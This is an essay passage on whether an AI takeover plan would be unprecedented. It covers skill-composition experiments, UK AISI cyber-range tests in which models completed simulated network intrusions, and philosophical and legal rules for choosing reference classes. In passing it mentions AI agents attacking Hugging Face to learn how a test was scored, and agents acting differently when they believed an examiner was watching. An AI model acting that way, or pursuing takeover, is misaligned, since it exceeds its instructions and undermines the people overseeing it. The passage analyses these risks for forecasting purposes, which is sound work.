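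Retrying a failed step helps only if the second attempt could go differently. A model that fails a step because it doesn't know how to do it will probably fail again, which leaves the plan's overall chance of success near 36%. Ten independent attempts at the whole plan, each with a 36% chance, would give about a 99% chance of at least one success, but if the model can't do one of the steps, all ten would fail there. In a takeover, the first failure might also alert people who could prevent a second attempt.

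The 95% is uncertain, because a success rate measured on one step alone may not hold after 19 others. If the true rate is 90%, the chance of completing the plan without retries is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. The calculation also applies only if somebody has already found the right 20 steps and put them in the right order, which may be the hardest part.

### Finding the level by experiment

One proposal is to use experiments to determine what counts as new. Researchers train a model on some cases and test it on others, which can contain new items in a familiar task, new combinations of familiar skills, or a new domain altogether. If the model handles new items but fails on new combinations, then new combinations count as new for that model in the sense required for step 2.

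*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how well language models combine skills. An evaluator picks a few skills at random from a list and asks a model to write a text that uses all of them. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 75,287,520 sets of five. GPT-4, then a leading model, did reasonably well on sets of five. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that it was combining skills in ways it hadn't seen in training, and so was more than a "stochastic parrot", critics' name for a program that stitches together pieces of its training text.

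The reasoning is that a program that could only repeat would succeed only on sets its training text had covered. If a model succeeds on a larger share of random sets than its training text could have covered, some of its successes must be new. The number of possible sets, 75 million, doesn't prove this by itself. A text that uses ten of the skills covers 252 sets of five, so about 300,000 such texts could cover every set if none of their sets overlapped. In real texts the sets overlap heavily and many skills are rare, so the conclusion is still plausible, but it depends on how often each skill occurs in the training text.

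A later paper, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), describes training a 13-billion-parameter model on texts that combined one to three skills, then testing it on skills kept out of training. It notes that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical skill and a logical one, so the way researchers sort the skills can make a test easier or harder.

How well a model handles a new problem also depends on the structure of the solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a number puzzle in which a model must reach a target by arithmetic. After training by trial and reward, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of shapes they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on those nested mostly on the right,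 such as 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)), which uses the same numbers and operations as the balanced example.

Training on combinations of skills seems to help models form new combinations. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), the models that generalised best had trained on a mixture of single skills and combinations of up to six. But recombining skills doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to organise data along one dimension improved only slightly at a version of the task with more dimensions. Training directly on the harder version helped much more.

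### From seen problems to unseen ones

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of novelty more systematically. They used nine simple planning domains, such as stacking blocks or carrying cars on a ferry. A domain fixes the kinds of action available, and each problem within it fixes the objects, the starting position and the goal.

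In their system, a language model turns a description of a situation into a list of numbers. A small added network then learns to predict the numbers for the situation that will follow a given action. The system ranks 128 possible next situations, and its prediction counts as correct if the right one is among the top five.

| What the test shared with the training | Right answer in the top five |
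|---|---|
| The same problems, with different moves held out | 99.7% |
| The same domain, with new problems | 54.6% |
| Nothing but eight other domains | 9.2% |
| Nothing but one other domain | 6.6% |
| Chance | 3.9% |

The fall from 99.7% to 54.6% exaggerates the effect of new problems, possibly by a lot, because the wrong answers were also harder to rule out in the test on new problems. On three of the domains, a method that learns nothing from training, always predicting that an action would change nothing, scored 73.7% on familiar problems but only 36.5% on new ones. The fall to near chance on new domains is more striking, since all nine domains share the same logic of objects, conditions and effects.

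How new a problem is depends on the learner as well as on whether the domain appeared in training. On new problems from the same three domains, the system averaged 56.8%, while a program that learned explicit rules for each kind of action from the same data scored 99.8%. In the ferry domain, 57.6% of the held-out moves combined an action with particular objects in a way that had never appeared in training, such as loading one specific car, but every kind of action had appeared. The rule-learning program treated these moves as further cases of actions it already knew, such as "load a car", so they were not new to it.

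Whether a case counted as new therefore depended on the learner as well as the case. The rule-learning program had an advantage, though, because it received each situation as a list of separate facts, which is rarely available in the real world.

Shlomi and colleagues also tested chains of predictions, in which the system used each answer as the starting point for the next. On the ferry domain, accuracy from the second step on was 94.1% when they replaced each prediction with the nearest real situation before continuing, and 46.7% when they did not. Without this correction, errors built up quickly even though the chains averaged only 2.2 steps.

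### Robots that always start with the burger

Robots provide a clearer example of familiar steps that don't add up to a familiar task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a simulated test of three models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In training, the models packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test, they were told to pack fries and then a drink.

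| Robot model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The models had practised packing all three items, but every training sequence began with the burger, so they tended to reach for it first whatever the instruction. Starting with the fries was new, even though they had practised each step. Someone who had seen only the separate steps would have expected a much higher score.

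Training of this kind gives a model no reason to learn that the order can change. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on either efficient plans or random sequences of permitted moves. The random sequences covered more situations and generally left the model with a more accurate grasp of which actions were possible, including on problems unlike those in its training. The robots' failure may therefore be due more to narrow training than to a permanent limit.

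Even how a task is written can determine whether a model succeeds on a longer version. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check whether plans of 11 to 100 actions worked, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. One task was Lights Out, a puzzle on a five-by-five grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. The researchers wrote the rules in two ways. The first had 25 actions, one per light, and the effect of each depended on which lights were already on. The second had 512 actions, one for each on/off combination of a light and its neighbours.

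The models scored no better than chance on longer plans with the first set of rules, and generalised perfectly with the second. Although the second set looks more complicated, each of its actions always has the same effect, so a model can tell whether a light is on by counting how many actions turned it on and how many turned it off. With the first set, the model has to work out whether the number of relevant presses is odd or even, and models of this type are known to have trouble generalising that to longer sequences. Because the puzzle was the same in both cases, nobody could have told from a description of the game alone whether the models could handle longer plans.

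Where one domain ends and another begins also depends partly on how the tasks are described. *SkillComposer* (2026) presents a method for writing reusable guidance for AI agents, trained on retail customer-service tasks. The guidance raised a small model's score on airline tasks by 13.7 points, to 82.5. It raised the score on telecoms tasks by only 2.5 points, to 95.6, partly because that score was already 93.1. Researchers can describe this as transfer to two new domains or as progress within one domain, customer service. Similarly, the best transfer between domains in Shlomi and colleagues' experiment, at 22.3%, was from ferries to parcel delivery, which both involve moving things from place to place.

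All of these experiments used small or specialised systems, so they don't show where skills stop carrying over in the leading models. Shlomi and colleagues gave some evidence on a much larger model, GPT-5.4. They asked it to choose the next situation from 128 options, and it was right 92% of the time for parcel delivery and 44% for ferries. They hadn't trained it on either domain, so the amount of held-out material doesn't explain the difference.

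### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The best public evidence on long chains of actions by leading models comes from simulated computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack. With the same amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

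If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, these averages would correspond to success rates of about 63% and 91% per step. A model at 91% would finish all 32 steps only about 5% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability can let a model complete several times as many steps. Raising the computing limit tenfold also improved results by up to 59%, presumably in part because it allowed more retries.

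AISI also estimates the length of security task that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend. But a long task can be routine, so this doesn't measure how well models handle anything new.

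A test in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) comes closer. It used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which security specialists had reviewed and which contained no deliberately planted way in. A model could solve earlier exercises of this kind by finding the route the designers had left, but in Zero Energy nobody knew in advance whether a route existed.

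Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with a technical fault stopping the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

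A system that couldn't recover from mistakes would be very unlikely to succeed twelve times in a row. If the attack had taken 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success and no retries, the chance of succeeding in all 12 runs would be about 1 in 220,000. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier simulations had produced this kind of behaviour.

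The result is strong evidence that these models' skills carry over to an unfamiliar network and to combinations that nobody had prepared for them. It is also evidence that the level of skill can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol could not do the task, but a model released a few months later could do it reliably, so a reassuring result about one model may soon be out of date. However, company networks are heavily documented, so the test provides little evidence about domains on which a model has learned less.

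Several features also made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, so failed attempts used up time and money but rarely ended the attack. This puts the test close to the second row of the table of 20 steps. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and the goal was narrow.

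### Carrying out a plan and thinking of one

AISI gave the models their goal, so Zero Energy tested whether they could carry out an attack, not whether they would have thought of one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats thinking of a takeover plan as a separate condition for an AI system that rationally seeks a takeover. The system must be able to make plans, act on them, and stick to them for long enough, and its search for plans must also include one for taking over.

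Carlsmith describes two ways a system's search for plans might leave out takeover. The system might not consider a plan that it would reject at once, as a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it. It could also overlook a plan that it would have chosen, as a person without a conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Only the second is a mistake by the system's own standards, and mentioning the plan would be enough to correct it.

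This suggests a better version of the argument from learned habits. A model might be capable of every part of a takeover and still never produce the overall plan, because nothing it learned suggests it. But language models learn from text, and people have written about AI takeover for decades, in novels and in debates like Hanson and Yudkowsky's, so the idea is familiar even though no takeover has happened. On a smaller scale, Murad and Yousef had discussed flying an airliner into a building years before anyone did it. A person who wanted a takeover could also suggest one to the model directly.

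The attack on Hugging Face is the more worrying evidence, because nobody suggested it. The agents' search for ways to pass a test was wide enough to include serious actions far outside their instructions. This doesn't show that the search would also include a takeover, because that would have been a very indirect way to find out how the test was scored.

Carlsmith counts a system as seeking a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to one. AI systems might also gain control through a series of smaller decisions, each made for an immediate purpose. No system would need to consider the final result, so the absence of a takeover plan from their search offers limited protection. Whether smaller decisions could add up to irreversible control is speculative, and no experiment has tried to measure it.

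### What remains untested

Zero Energy took hours or days and involved one kind of expertise. A takeover would probably require a system to combine several kinds, such as breaking into computers, acquiring money, persuading people and running institutions. The experiments on skill combinations mixed rhetorical devices, arithmetic operations or puzzle moves. They give some reason to expect new combinations to be easier than new skills, but it is unclear whether a takeover would need new combinations or new skills.

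Another large gap is the effect of opposition, since in most of these tests the environment stays the same while the model tries again. People facing a takeover could change passwords, shut down machines, warn one another and set traps, so the model's success rate at each step might fall as the attempt went on. Failures would also become correlated, since one discovery could expose many parts of the plan. An experiment could add human defenders to a simulated network, but they might behave differently because they knew it was an exercise. The models might too, as the agents at OpenAI did when they assumed that an examiner was reading their work.

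Irreversibility may be the hardest feature to test. Researchers who run a simulation for a week can find out whether people regained control in that time, but not whether they would have done so in the following year.

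## Whether any rule fixes the right level of description

Researchers can test which new tasks a model can handle, but they can't stage a takeover to learn which of its features matter, so anyone judging a takeover plan has to choose a description without experimental evidence. The rules people tried on Alfred and Shonubi mostly needed statistics on earlier cases. Philosophers, computer scientists and judges have proposed other rules that select the description itself, and some of these could in principle cover a plan nobody has tried.

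### Scarlet, red or coloured?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo suggested in 1992 that a good description of a cause includes what made a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains the idea with one of Yablo's examples. Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thought it better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did, because "scarlet" doesn't show that she would have pecked at any other red. He called the red colour more *proportional* to its effect.

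| Description of the target | Would she peck at everything that fits? | Would she ignore everything that doesn't fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured | No, because blue fits | Yes |
| Red | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet | Yes | No, because crimson doesn't fit |

"Red" is the right description because of how the pigeon works, not because it has a medium amount of detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* points out that red is specific compared with colour and general compared with scarlet. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the right description and "red" would be too broad. Salmon's homogeneous classes rest on a similar idea, but Yablo's rule concerns causes, so it could apply to a single event with no record of earlier cases.

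This rule removes dates and names from the description of a takeover plan, since they presumably make no difference to the result. Whether the word "AI" stays depends on the plan. If the plan relies on bribing officials who would take money from anybody, the fact that the briber is an AI system makes no difference, and history has plenty of precedents. If the plan works only because an AI system can run a thousand copies of itself and so needs no human conspirators who might confess, "AI" belongs in the description and the plan is new.

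The answer also depends on which effect we want to explain. Software flaws explain how an intruder could get into Hugging Face, and it hardly matters who used them. But to explain why hundreds of attackers went after a company that no person had chosen, we have to mention AI agents. For a takeover, "people lose control for a week" and "people never regain control" are different effects and may have different proportional causes.

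The rule's main weakness is that it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Sophie's trainer can show her a crimson card and then a blue one, but nobody can rerun a takeover with human plotters in place of AI systems. A defender of the rule could answer that people can test parts of a plan separately. Simulated attacks on company networks do show whether some steps depend on who takes them, but they don't show whether the whole plan would depend on who carries it out.

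The two tests in the table also face a logical difficulty. Suppose Sophie pecks at anything when somebody tickles her chin. "Red, or shown during a tickle" then passes both tests, while "red" fails the second, because a tickled Sophie would peck at blue. Yet it seems wrong to say that the longer description gives the true cause of her pecking at a scarlet card on an ordinary day. We can object that it combines two causes with "or", but then we need a way to tell a single property from an artificial one.

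### Grue emeralds and frozen water

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes a property artificial. Suppose an object is *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined in 2030 or later.

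Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. The word "bleen" means the reverse of "grue", blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

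Goodman's solution was to look at which terms people have used in past predictions. "Green" has featured in many and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better *entrenched*. For Goodman, entrenchment makes a term *projectible*, the quality that Kyburg's rule requires of a class. W. V. Quine added in 1969 that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Evolution presumably favoured a sense that worked, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die young. Science then corrects this inborn sense. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because they know more about how the animals evolved.

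Entrenchment supports broad descriptions of a takeover, because people have made predictions about thefts, coups and conquests for centuries and hardly any about "agent collectives". Under the old terms, the plan has many precedents. Goodman allowed a new term to inherit some entrenchment from an older one, but it is unclear whether "agent collective" should inherit from "gang" or from "computer program".

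A rule that favours familiar terms is likely to fail when something unfamiliar arrives. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century of an Indian prince who had only seen liquid water and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The hypothesis that water is liquid above a certain temperature and solid below it would have seemed contrived to him, much like "grue", because the change it described lay just beyond his experience. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly from what he knew, even though he was wrong about ice.

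The claim that attempts to seize permanent control fail when people make them but succeed when AI systems do is contrived in the same way, and it fits the historical record perfectly. So does the claim that all such attempts fail. Entrenchment favours the second claim, but a good reason to believe either would have to come from knowing whether AI systems differ from people in ways that determine whether such attempts succeed, as temperature determines whether water freezes.

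Quine's version handles this better because it lets people regroup cases as they learn about causes. The intruders at Hugging Face looked like burglars until the investigators read their reasoning and found something closer to students cheating on an exam. But people can regroup a case this way only after investigating it, so the method doesn't help them group an event that hasn't happened. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* cites a later remark by Goodman that makes the problem worse. He suspected that similarity doesn't guide people's predictions at all, and that people learn what to count as similar by making predictions.

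### The shortest message

The computer scientist Jorma Rissanen proposed a rule in 1978 that turns the choice of description into arithmetic. It goes by the name of minimum description length. Imagine sending somebody the complete record of past cases in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. The message has two parts. The first states a general pattern, H, and the second supplies whatever the pattern leaves open about the data, D. The best pattern is the one that minimises

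L(H) + L(D | H),

where L is a length in bits. A crude pattern is short to state but leaves a lot for the second part. A very detailed one leaves little for the second part but takes a long time to state.

In the rodeo example, suppose the receiver already has a list of the 1,000 people there, with eight facts about each, such as whether the person was a scout. The sender wants to tell the receiver who paid.

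| How the sender divides the crowd | Bits for the pattern | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class for everyone | 10.0 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Scouts and everyone else | 16.4 | 13.3 | 29.7 |
| The ten who paid and everyone else | 91.2 | 0 | 91.2 |

With a single class, the sender states how many people paid and then which ten, out of about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. If the sender divides the crowd into scouts and others, they use 3 bits to pick one of the eight facts and 13.4 bits to state how many people paid in each group. The sender then only has to identify the one scout who didn't pay and the one non-scout who did.

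The last row is the after-the-fact class that AIC wrongly favored. It ranks last here because the sender needs 77.8 bits to list its members before the class becomes useful.

The result still depends on the coding language. If the sender and receiver had agreed beforehand on a 3-bit name for those ten people, the after-the-fact class would take 16.4 bits in total and rank first. Mathematicians have partly answered this problem by showing that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters in a record of millions of cases, but in a short record it can be larger than the rest of the message, and a speaker of Goodman's "grue" language would get different answers from ours.

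Minimum description length would not give AI takeover its own category, because none has happened. Defining the category would lengthen the first part of the message, and with no cases to describe, it couldn't shorten the second. A takeover plan would stay under older categories such as coups and computer intrusions. A new category is worth adding only when it shortens the message as a whole. If it takes 20 bits to define and saves 4 bits on each incident, it breaks even at the fifth incident. "Break-ins by AI agents" may already have passed that point, but nobody should want to wait for five takeovers before giving them a category.

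A supporter could reply that short theories sometimes cover events with no precedent, as Newton's laws did for the first moon rocket. This is a good reply where such a theory exists, but no comparable theory exists for AI systems and political power.

### The father, the neighbour and the footnote

Judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, so they choose levels of description all the time. Justice Antonin Scalia tried to give them a rule for choosing the level in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989).

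Carole D. gave birth to a daughter, Victoria, in 1981 while married to Gerald D. Blood tests showed a 98.07% probability that the father was a neighbour, Michael H. Michael had lived with Carole and Victoria at times and treated Victoria as his child. But California law presumed that Carole's husband was the father and gave Michael no way to prove otherwise. He argued that the Constitution protected his relationship with Victoria. The Constitution doesn't mention such a right, so much of the argument concerned whether American tradition had protected one.

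Justice William Brennan, who dissented, looked for a tradition of protecting parenthood. Scalia looked for a tradition of protecting the natural father of a child conceived in adultery, found that tradition was firmly against such fathers, and ruled against Michael. He asked why Brennan should stop at parenthood instead of using the broader category of "emotional attachments in general". His own rule was to use "the most specific level" at which a relevant tradition could be found. If there were no tradition either way about fathers of children conceived in adultery, judges would consider natural fathers in general. Scalia's rule is close to Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule, but uses traditions instead of statistics. Scalia thought that vaguer traditions left judges free to impose their own views and present them as society's.

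*Footnote 6* (Cook, 1991) called this perhaps the most comprehensive attempt to limit the rights that judges may read into the Constitution's guarantee of due process. But only one other justice joined the footnote. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the rest of Scalia's opinion but refused to "foreclose the unanticipated" by fixing one method in advance. She pointed out that the Court had sometimes used broader traditions.

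*Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights* (Tribe and Dorf, 1990) argues that no "most specific level" exists, because specificity has no single scale. To make the point, Tribe and Dorf borrowed a line Scalia had used in another case, about asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". They started from a more detailed description than Scalia's: the natural father of a child conceived in an adulterous but long-standing relationship, who had played a large if irregular part in her early life. Probably no tradition covers exactly that, so a judge has to drop one of the facts. Dropping the father's part in the child's life leads to Scalia's description, and Michael loses, while dropping the adultery leads to something like Brennan's, and Michael may well win. Scalia's rule gives no reason to drop one fact before the other.

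A takeover plan has the same structure. Dropping the AI actors from its description puts it in a class with conquests, while dropping the irreversibility puts it with incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Both classes are one step more general than the full description, but we would draw different lessons from them.

Tribe and Dorf rejected the defense that the footnote is a useful discipline that at least makes judges work to control their biases. They thought the rule let judges hide value judgments behind an appearance of neutrality, and they preferred to look at which facts earlier courts had treated as essential to their decisions. That works better in law than elsewhere, because judges write down their reasons, while there is no official statement of which facts were essential to a coup. Scalia's challenge is still fair that critics who reject the most specific level should state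 some other criterion.

### Clearly established, or simply obvious

Scalia himself had supplied a criterion in an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case, *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), about when people can sue officials for damages. American officials have immunity unless they violate "clearly established" law. An FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant, looking for a suspected bank robber who wasn't there. Scalia, writing for the majority, recognised that the test "depends substantially upon the level of generality" at which a court states the law. The right to due process is clearly established, so if a court could state the law that generally, every violation of due process would break clearly established law and immunity would disappear. But he also said that a court needn't have already ruled "the very action in question" illegal. The law had to be clear enough for a reasonable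 official to understand that the action was illegal.

This rule is better than the footnote's because it gives a reason for the level of description. The immunity exists so that officials can tell in advance what might get them sued, so the description has to be specific enough to warn them. That still leaves a wide range of possible levels. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), a police sergeant had removed a protester from a sit-in at the Vermont capitol by twisting her arm behind her back and putting pressure on her wrist. A lower court pointed to an earlier case in which police had used the same hold on protesters who resisted only passively. The majority required a "high degree of specificity" and said the earlier case didn't establish that the hold was illegal after repeated warnings.

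Three justices dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the earlier case had also involved warnings, and that on the protester's account the sergeant applied the hold before warning her. She argued that if the difference was what he said after he took hold of her arm, the majority was in effect demanding an identical case, which the Court had repeatedly said it didn't require.

An exception covers conduct so bad that no precedent is necessary. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Texas prisoner who said officers had kept him for six days in cells filthy with human waste. A lower court had granted the officers immunity because no earlier case clearly covered a stay of only six days. The justices reversed this because any reasonable officer should have realised that such treatment was unconstitutional. Plaintiffs rarely succeed on any ground, though. According to the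 ABA Journal, the Court dealt with immunity in 30 cases from 1982 to 2020, and plaintiffs had won only two before this one. The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) acknowledged the exception for an "obvious case" but held that it didn't apply to the arrest of some partygoers.

These rules cover officials, but a company whose AI agents caused a disaster might similarly argue that nothing like it had happened before. Under the standard in *Zorn*, that excuse would succeed for almost any first event, but under the exception it would fail if the danger was plain enough. The exception is sensible for assigning blame, because people can recognise some wrongs without a precedent. It is much less useful for forecasting, because knowing that a permanent takeover would obviously be wrong doesn't help us estimate how likely one is.

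### A guard, a forecaster and a regulator

Scalia's reasoning about immunity suggests that the right level depends on what the description is for. A guard watching a computer network needs descriptions of what shows up on a screen, such as "a program is copying far more data than usual". The guard doesn't need to know whether the intruder is a person or an AI system, as long as the alarm goes off. A forecaster needs a class with enough cases to give a stable rate. A regulator needs a description that inspectors can check and that also covers models nobody has built yet. The same plan can therefore be familiar to the guard and new to the regulator without either being wrong.

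*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* relies on this idea when it denies that the reference-class problem is a problem. One of its examples is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. Say that carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and going without one in the rain causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella is better when 1 − p is less than 3p, or when p is above 25%. This person needs forecasts that are right on average for the days with a forecast above 25% and for the days with one below it. Someone who weighed the two annoyances differently would need a different grouping of days, but neither person has to know the one true probability of rain on a particular day.

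The paper also explains why a method that has been accurate should stay accurate. Imagine a method whose forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases. In some samples of d cases it will look much better than it is, with an average error below 0.05. The share of such samples is at most about

exp(−d × 0.15² / 2).

The limit is roughly 10% for samples of 200 cases and 0.4% for samples of 500, so a long run of good results is strong evidence. For ten cases the limit is 89%, which offers almost no protection. The calculation assumes that the sample is representative of future cases.

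*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* accepts that calibration is too much to expect when someone makes only a few very high-stakes decisions. It suggests judging the general policy behind a decision instead, and says that more risk aversion may be sensible in such cases. This advice is reasonable, but it largely gives up on calibration for predictions of a takeover, which can't be checked repeatedly the way daily rain forecasts can.

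Saying that the right level depends on one's purpose therefore answers the question for the guard and the regulator, who can discover that they chose badly when intruders slip past or inspectors can't apply the rule. It doesn't help someone who simply wants to know how likely a takeover is, since wanting the truth doesn't favour one class over another. Some purposes also shouldn't be indulged, such as a company's wish to calm its investors, which a broad description with many harmless precedents would serve very well. People who appeal to purpose should at least state it before they see which verdict it produces.

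Sometimes knowing what decision an estimate is for makes it unnecessary to choose a level. Suppose an attack would cost a company $100 million, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs $1 million. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the attack succeeding is above 1%. If the estimate is 3% from a broad class of attacks and 25% from a narrow one, the company should buy the precaution either way. But if the precaution costs $10 million, the chance has to be above 10%, so the company should buy it if the narrow class is the right one and not if the broad class is.

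### Mixing a broad rate with a narrow one

The company doesn't have to pick one class. Suppose the 3% comes from thousands of attacks of all kinds, and the 25% from only four attacks by AI agents, one of which succeeded. Four cases are too few to trust and too relevant to ignore. Statisticians often deal with this by treating the broad class as if it were a limited number of extra cases. With a broad rate of b and a weight of m cases, and k successes in n cases in the narrow class, the estimate is

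(m × b + k) / (m + n).

If the broad class gets the weight of 20 cases, it contributes 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 successes. The estimate is (0.6 + 1) / 24, or about 6.7%, so the company should not buy the $10 million precaution. Actuaries use a version of this method to set premiums for customers with short records. They would call 4/24, or one sixth, the credibility of the narrow class, meaning that the estimate lies one sixth of the way from 3% to 25%.

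Two things in the formula are still a matter of choice, the broad class and its weight.

| Weight of the broad class | Estimate if the broad rate is 3% | Estimate if the broad rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 20 cases | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 cases | 3.8% | 10.6% |

The second column of estimates might come from attacks on companies with equally weak security. With that class, the company should buy the precaution at any of these weights, whereas with the 3% class it should buy only if the weight is 8 or less.

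Data can sometimes determine the weight. In the usual model, a weight of 20 means that the true success rates of different kinds of attacker vary around 3% with a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. A weight of 5 implies a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a weight of 100 implies less than 2. An insurer with records on hundreds of kinds of customer can measure how much they really differ. A security firm might be able to do the same for kinds of attacker, though probably not yet for AI agents.

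For a takeover, k and n are both zero, so the formula becomes (m × b) / m, which is just b. Whatever the weight, the estimate equals the broad class's rate until somebody attempts a takeover. With a broad rate of 3% and a weight of 20, ten failed attempts would lower the estimate to 2%. The formula also assumes that the narrow class lies inside one broad class. A takeover belongs both to seizures of power and to unauthorised actions by AI agents, and the formula doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

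Another way of mixing is to estimate the probability that the new details matter. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that an attempt by AI systems would go like others in the broad class, where the chance of success is 3%, and a 10% chance that AI makes enough difference to raise the chance of success to 40%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40%, which is again 6.7%. If the 10% rises to 30%, the estimate becomes 14.1%.

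The 10% and the 40% have to come from arguments about causes, such as whether AI systems could do without soldiers or whether people could switch them off in time, because they can't come from the historical record. This doesn't make the numbers any more reliable, but it lets two people who disagree about a takeover find out whether they disagree about the 3%, the 10% or the 40%.
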